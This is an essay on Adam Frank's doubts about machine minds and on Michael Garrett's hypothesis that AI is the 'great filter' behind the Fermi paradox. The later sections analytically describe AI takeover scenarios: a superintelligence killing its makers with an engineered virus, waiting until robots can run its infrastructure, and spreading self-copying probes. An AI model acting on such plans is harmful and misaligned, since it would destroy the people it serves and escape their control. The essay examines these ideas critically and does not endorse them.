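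Frank questioned whether machines could have minds in his 2023 book, as one of his four objections to machine aliens. His May 2024 essay was about whether AI could be alive, and that December he told Fridman that agency in silicon was possible but that current language models didn't have it. A 2025 interview with Macro Hive, a financial research firm, covered "AI, Consciousness and the Illusion of Mind in Machines", according to the firm's list of topics. In the Jonas essay, Frank wrote that we live in "the age of maximum AI hype" and that there were basic technical reasons to doubt that superintelligence was imminent, but he didn't say what they were.

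Dawson and colleagues described Frank as an astrobiologist who "doubts AI's capacity to think" in their headline for his appearance on Rochester radio on October 5, 2026. The station chose that wording, and Macro Hive wrote the topic list, so neither is good evidence of exactly what Frank believes. "Think" could mean solving hard problems, solving them the way people do, or being aware of doing so. The distinction matters because AI was solving some very hard problems by that autumn.

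### Theorems and feelings

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

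A cleaner test came on October 16, when Anthropic (October 2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its models had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm solves a basic logic problem faster than would be possible if a widely used conjecture were true. Ten days later, Axiom Math (October 2026) announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, working under its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of a 15,000-page proof in 24 days.

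These results make Frank's 2023 doubt much harder to maintain. He wrote that it wasn't clear AI would *ever* reach anything like general intelligence, and three years later it was solving problems that had defeated the best human mathematicians. The results also undercut the Jonas essay's premise that only living systems "indisputably" display intelligence. One can still dispute whether AI is intelligent, but only by defining intelligence as something other than the ability to solve difficult new problems.

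Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. If "general" means at least as good as a competent person at everything, AI was not yet general by late 2026. But a civilization could presumably spread between the stars despite a few gaps in its abilities.

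We can't learn from the theorems whether the machines felt anything while proving them. A computer checks a proof line by line, and it would accept the same lines whether or not the prover had experiences. Asking the models doesn't help much, since they learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Frank can't use a model's failures as evidence that it feels nothing either, because if Jonas is right, bacteria feel something even though they can't do mathematics.

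Frank could therefore give up his doubt about machines' abilities and keep everything in *The Blind Spot*. The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds roughly this combination of views. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he grants that today's AI systems are arguably already intelligent but doubts that they are conscious.

### The case for machine minds

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, thinks the gap between minds and machines is closing. He argued this in November 2026 in Big Think, which also publishes Frank. *Descartes drew a line between humans and machines. AI is blurring it* (Downes, 2026) quotes the central passage with approval. Agüera y Arcas says that language models learn as we do, by generalizing from examples and feedback to broader patterns, rather than merely imitating. He grants that they don't work the way brains do and aren't equivalent to people, but he finds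 it "increasingly tenuous" to say that human minds and AI have nothing in common.

Frank could accept nearly all of this, because it is about learning. To argue that machines could also have experiences, a defender of machine minds needs to add that experience depends on what a system does, whatever its material. In a well-known thought experiment that supports this claim, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. You would behave as before and say that you felt fine. It seems strange to suppose that your experience would vanish when one particular chip was installed, or slowly fade while you kept insisting that it hadn't.

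This does little to undermine Frank's view, since he already allows for minds in silicon. He objects to the idea that software without a body could have a mind. Fridman suggested to him that imitation might be enough, since babies become people partly by imitating others. Frank said that was possible, but he is drawn to the theory that thinking takes place in a body that acts in a world with other bodies. He illustrated it with a story about the biologist Jonas Salk, who pointed to his head when the cyberneticist Gregory Bateson asked where his mind was. "No, no, no, out here," Bateson said. Frank added that the body could be a robot's. The patient with the chips still has a body, so Frank can agree that the patient is conscious and still deny that a language model is.

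Frank has more trouble explaining why a body should matter for experience as well as for ability. Dreamers hardly move or sense their surroundings, yet they have vivid experiences. He could answer that a dreamer's brain is still keeping a body alive, which brings him back to autopoiesis and the self-building probe.

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, the biologist Michael Levin puts living and non-living systems on one spectrum rather than dividing them sharply. He thinks an orthopedic surgeon should treat your body as a machine and a psychotherapist shouldn't, and that we can only find out what a system can do by experiment. Experiments work well for testing abilities, but researchers haven't agreed on one that would detect experience, and astronomers couldn't carry one out on a planet 40 light-years away.

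## AI as the reason we see no one

An AI could wipe out its makers whether or not it felt anything. Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (*Acta Astronautica*, 2024) that AI brings down almost every technological species, and that this is why astronomers have found no sign of any.

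Garrett assumes that other civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that they all develop AI early on. Rival groups would build it into their weapons even before it became superintelligent, and it could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war faster than anyone could intervene. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in every intellectual task, probably wouldn't need its makers and might see them as a nuisance because they use so much energy and space. Garrett suggests that it could kill them with an engineered virus. He doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because he can't see what an AI would gain from a body that needs so much upkeep.

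A species with settlements on several planets would be safer. It could test advanced AI somewhere isolated, and if AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the disaster. But Garrett expects ASI to arrive first. AI depends mostly on computing, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and fragile bodies. He thinks ASI could be a few decades away, but a self-sustaining civilization on several planets could take many decades or possibly centuries. If every species develops the two technologies in that order, nearly all would collapse while still on one planet. Garrett puts L, the time a civilization stays detectable, at roughly 100 to 200 years.

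His remedies are strict global regulation of AI, which he calls "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve", and faster progress toward living on other planets.

### Almost every civilization

To estimate how many civilizations there are, Garrett takes 0.1 per year for the astronomical factors in the Drake equation and 0.1 for the chance that life, intelligence and technology all follow. Together these give one new civilization per century, so the number alive at any time is

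N = 0.01 × L

His L therefore gives one or two in the whole galaxy, where an L of a million years would give 10,000.

Garrett admits that the second 0.1 is optimistic and that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If it were one in a million, a new civilization would appear only once every ten million years. Even if each one lasted a million years, the galaxy would usually be empty, and we wouldn't need AI to explain why we see no one.

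The filter also has to stop nearly every species, because a few long-lived survivors would greatly raise the average lifetime. *Relative Likelihood of Success in the Searches for Primitive versus Intelligent Extraterrestrial Life* (2018) considers a case where 1% of technological species last about 100 million years. At Garrett's rate, about 10,000 of these long-lived species would be alive now, even if the other 99% died within two centuries. Fewer than one species in a million could get through the filter if that number were to fall below one. In The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, Garrett asks whether AI could be a threshold that "prevents most life from evolving into space-faring civilisations", but stopping most life would not be nearly enough to explain why we see no one.

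This is a lot to expect of a danger that depends partly on politics. Garrett recommends regulation, so he must think it has some chance of working. If one species in a thousand regulated AI well enough to last 100 million years, the galaxy would hold about 1,000 such species.

### Dolphins in a small pool

Frank doesn't appear to have replied to Garrett's paper or to similar ones, so any comparison has to draw on what he has said elsewhere. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said L is the factor we care about most because we are "staring at multiple guns pointing at us", and he named nuclear war, climate change and AI. He also thought it quite possible that human culture would last only another 200 years. He could therefore accept Garrett's figure for L, but he disputes that there is a silence to explain.

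Frank divides the Fermi paradox in two. The indirect version is the question of why telescopes have found no signals, and he thinks nobody has had the money to look properly. Jason Wright and his students added up past radio searches, accounting for the stars observed, the frequencies used and the time spent. Frank bases his comparison with a hot tub's worth of ocean on their total. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) compares the situation to finding no dolphins in a small pool's worth of seawater and concluding that the ocean has none.

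Garrett partly agrees. He writes that if only a handful of civilizations exist, today's radio telescopes have a minimal chance of finding one, because they see so little of the sky at a time. Frank made a similar point when talking to Carroll. Unless there are a great many civilizations, he said, "good luck" to anyone looking for ones that last only 200 years.

But if the surveys would probably miss two civilizations, they might well miss 10,000, so their failure to find any is poor evidence that there are only two. If 10,000 civilizations were spread evenly over the galaxy's disc, the nearest would typically be more than 400 light-years from us, and radio leakage like ours is hard to detect even from nearby stars. We could easily hear nothing whether L is 200 years or a million.

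The ocean comparison does much less to explain why we haven't seen very conspicuous aliens. A swimmer can miss every dolphin in the sea but would probably notice if it were full of oil rigs. Garrett points out that astronomers have also seen no sign of galaxy-spanning civilizations, which they could notice without searching star by star.

### Gaps in a settled galaxy

The direct version of the paradox is the question of why aliens aren't here. Frank's group tried to answer it without guessing at what aliens want. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated settlements that send ships to nearby stars, where new settlements send out ships of their own, and let the stars drift as real stars do. Even with very slow ships, the drift alone carries settlements across the galaxy within about 300 million years, so the galaxy has had plenty of time to fill up.

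They then let the settlements die. If a settlement lasts T_s years on average and needs T_l years to reach another usable system, the settled fraction of usable systems levels off at

X = 1 − T_l/T_s

If settlements last a million years and take 500,000 years to reach another system, half of the usable systems are empty at any time. If settlements die before they can reach another system, the whole population dies out.

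In one case, where 3% of star systems were usable and settlements lasted a million years, there was about a 10% chance that Earth would have had no visitors for at least the last million years. In another, where settlements survived only in a few clusters, the chance was about 89%. Frank told Fridman that regions could stay empty for "millions of years", but that is unlikely in the 10% case. If visits come at random, a 10% chance of one million years without visitors means a 1% chance of two million and a one in ten billion chance of ten million.

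Frank's argument still allows for visits to Earth in the distant past. He and the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt have argued that if a civilization had existed here 100 million years ago and lasted 10,000 years, we would find at most some odd chemistry in the rocks. So Earth only has to have gone unvisited for as long as we would still notice traces of a visit, and the team leaves the length of that period to future work.

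A bigger problem for Frank is that the gaps depend on settlements dying. In the example where half the systems are empty, raising the settlements' lifetime from one million years to 100 million leaves only 0.5% of systems empty. Frank doubts that aliens would be machines but doesn't rule it out. If the settlers were machines that lasted much longer than living settlers, his explanation for why nobody is here would be much weaker.

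### Easy steps and bad news

The "pessimism line", Frank's threshold for whether humans are the first civilization anywhere, might seem to count against Garrett, but it has no bearing on L. Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, estimate that the observable universe has 4 × 10^21 planets in habitable zones, where a planet could have liquid water. They then ask how unlikely civilization would have to be, per planet, for the expected number in all of history to be just 0.01:

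0.01 / (4 × 10^21) = 2.5 × 10^−24

In interviews, Frank gives the line as 10^−22, about 40 times higher than the published one. His figure is close to another in the paper, 2.5 × 10^−22, the chance per planet at which the expected number of civilizations is one. The published line is more cautious because a chance just below 10^−22 would still make other civilizations fairly likely.

Both figures count every civilization that has ever existed, however briefly. At Garrett's rate of one per century, the Milky Way would have produced 100 million civilizations in ten billion years, whether each lasted 200 years or a million. A galaxy can be far above the pessimism line and still be what Fridman called a "graveyard of civilizations". *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) extends the method to civilizations that are active now, which are the ones Garrett is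 asking about.

Frank has also criticized an influential argument that intelligent life is rare. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that humans appeared fairly late in the period when the Sun will allow life on Earth. He saw no reason why the evolution of intelligence should take about as long as a star lasts. If it usually took much less time, intelligence should have appeared early on Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, because a few steps are extremely unlikely, and that most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

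In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Frank and his co-authors reply that life and the planet evolved together. Animals with big brains need a lot of oxygen, for example, and microbes took billions of years to put enough of it into the air. We may have arrived late because Earth couldn't have supported us sooner. A step that seems to have happened only once may not have been hard, because evidence of other cases may have disappeared, or the first species to succeed may have left no room for a second. Frank and his co-authors conclude that creatures like us are more probable than Carter's model implies, though they don't say that humans were inevitable.

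This doesn't show that intelligence is common. A planet that needs 20 billion years to build up its oxygen is probably no more likely to produce intelligence than one where some step is almost impossible.

But the more Frank persuades us that the early steps were easy, the more dangerous our future looks under Robin Hanson's idea of the Great Filter. The Milky Way has about 60 billion planets in habitable zones, by Frank and Sullivan's count. If none of them has ever produced a civilization that spreads through space, the chance of any given planet doing so is probably below about one in 60 billion. If the chance of reaching our stage is one in ten billion, a one in six chance of going further is low enough. If the chance of reaching our stage is one in a thousand, the chance of going further has to be about one in 60 million.

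He can avoid this conclusion because he doesn't accept that no civilization has spread. Garrett can't avoid it as easily, but he doesn't need to, because he already believes that civilizations arise often and soon die out.

### Centuries from Mars

Frank has his own account of why civilizations might not last long. When life on Earth was new, there was too little of it to affect the planet much, and Frank calls that early biosphere immature. It became mature when it grew large enough to damp some changes in the climate. By this standard our technosphere is still immature. It is only a couple of centuries old and is already damaging the conditions it needs.

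Long before the current interest in AI, Frank and Sullivan asked in *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013) how long species with energy-intensive technology last on average. Frank told Fridman that, according to his later models, every technological civilization probably triggers its own climate crisis. The outcome then depends on whether it can change its technology in time.

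Heavy energy use is a better candidate for a universal danger than AI, because every civilization has to get rid of waste heat, while Garrett has to assume that every species builds ASI and loses control of it. But a crisis need not cause extinction. Frank says that the biosphere will survive us, but that we could lose the mild climate of the last 10,000 years. Machines could probably do without that climate, so this danger might end a biological civilization but not the machines that succeed it.

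Garrett and Frank differ most clearly over Mars. Frank would love to see people settle the solar system, and calls it the "prize" for getting through climate change, nuclear war and AI, but he doesn't think settling other planets will help us get through them. A self-sufficient base would need an entire material economy of its own, which he thinks is two to three centuries away, and until then a disaster on Earth would doom the base as well. Fridman suggested that an emergency might speed things up, but Frank still thought we would do better to deal with the threats directly.

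Garrett's numbers support Frank here. We have had radio telescopes for nearly a century, so if L is 100 to 200 years, we have about another century at most. Garrett acknowledges that settling other planets may take centuries, which would be too late.

A colony on Mars could escape a virus or a nuclear war on Earth, but a hostile ASI could follow the colonists. Garrett writes that machines would be especially well adapted to space, so it is hard to see why people would be safer from them there. The remaining remedy is regulation, which he thinks may be impossible.

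### What becomes of the AI

The main objection to Garrett's theory is that an ASI that killed its makers would still exist. It would use energy and give off heat, and astronomers could look for it as they would for any other technology. So replacing biological civilizations with machines would not explain why we see no one.

Garrett answers that the machines are destroyed too. He refers to calamities that destroy "both a biological and post-biological technical civilisation", and he takes the lack of galaxy-wide civilizations as further evidence of a filter. A nuclear war could destroy both if it came before the machines could maintain themselves. An engineered virus wouldn't, because it kills only the makers.

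One possible explanation is that AI takes over too early. Power stations and chip factories need people to run them, so an AI that killed everyone before it had robots to do the work might break down within a few years. But an AI clever enough to defeat its makers would presumably foresee this and wait until it had the robots.

A civilization could also go quiet without dying. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that accelerating technology shrinks the window in which we could detect one. Garrett defines L by radio, so L would be short if an ASI stopped leaking radio waves and stayed at home, even though the machines lived on. He would then have to explain why almost no ASIs ever left home.

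Hanson expects some civilizations to keep expanding for millions of years, remaking whole galaxies as they go, but he estimates that only about one appears per million galaxies. At Garrett's rate, a million galaxies like ours would produce 100 trillion civilizations in ten billion years. If both estimates are right, only one in 100 trillion civilizations ever expands this way, either as a living species or as the AI that replaced it. It seems far more likely that civilizations arise much less often than Garrett assumes.

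Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) that AI makes the Fermi paradox worse. He thinks the turning point comes when AI can run and extend an industry away from its home planet, which he guesses is 50 to 200 years away for humans. After that, sending probes to other stars would take so little of a civilization's resources that somebody would do it. A ten-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly the sunlight that falls on one square kilometer of space near Earth in nine hours. That leaves out losses at launch and the energy needed to slow down at the other end, but even a hundred times as much would be trivial for a civilization with industry in space. Launching one probe a year would reach the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years in about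 10,000 years, plus travel time. If each probe then built two or three more, there could be millions within a few million years.

Ivliev is partly answering the astronomer Sergey Popov, who suggested that rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire. Ivliev agrees about empires but thinks that even a rational AI would want backups. He writes the condition for making them as pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe at home, V is the value of surviving it and c is the cost of the probes. The formula omits the chance that the backup fails and any risk that the probes become rivals. A cautious AI might worry a good deal about sending out copies of itself that it could never control. But Ivliev's argument needs only a few AIs to send probes anyway, and an ASI that had killed its makers would still have the same reasons to make backups.

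He concludes that probably no old civilization in our part of the galaxy ever reached this stage. That conclusion is compatible with Garrett's theory if AI usually destroys itself along with its makers, but it is equally compatible with intelligent life being very rare.

Ivliev also predicts that the probes would be small, quiet and often dormant, which weakens his inference from their absence, since hardly anyone has looked for them. Frank thinks the Moon would be a good place to start. Visits by aliens are "not high" on his list of likely events, but he told Fridman that his group had calculated that an Apollo lander would last there for hundreds of millions to billions of years before tiny meteorites wore it away. Spacecraft have already photographed the Moon in detail, and when researchers tested a program on images of the area around one Apollo site, it found the lander immediately.
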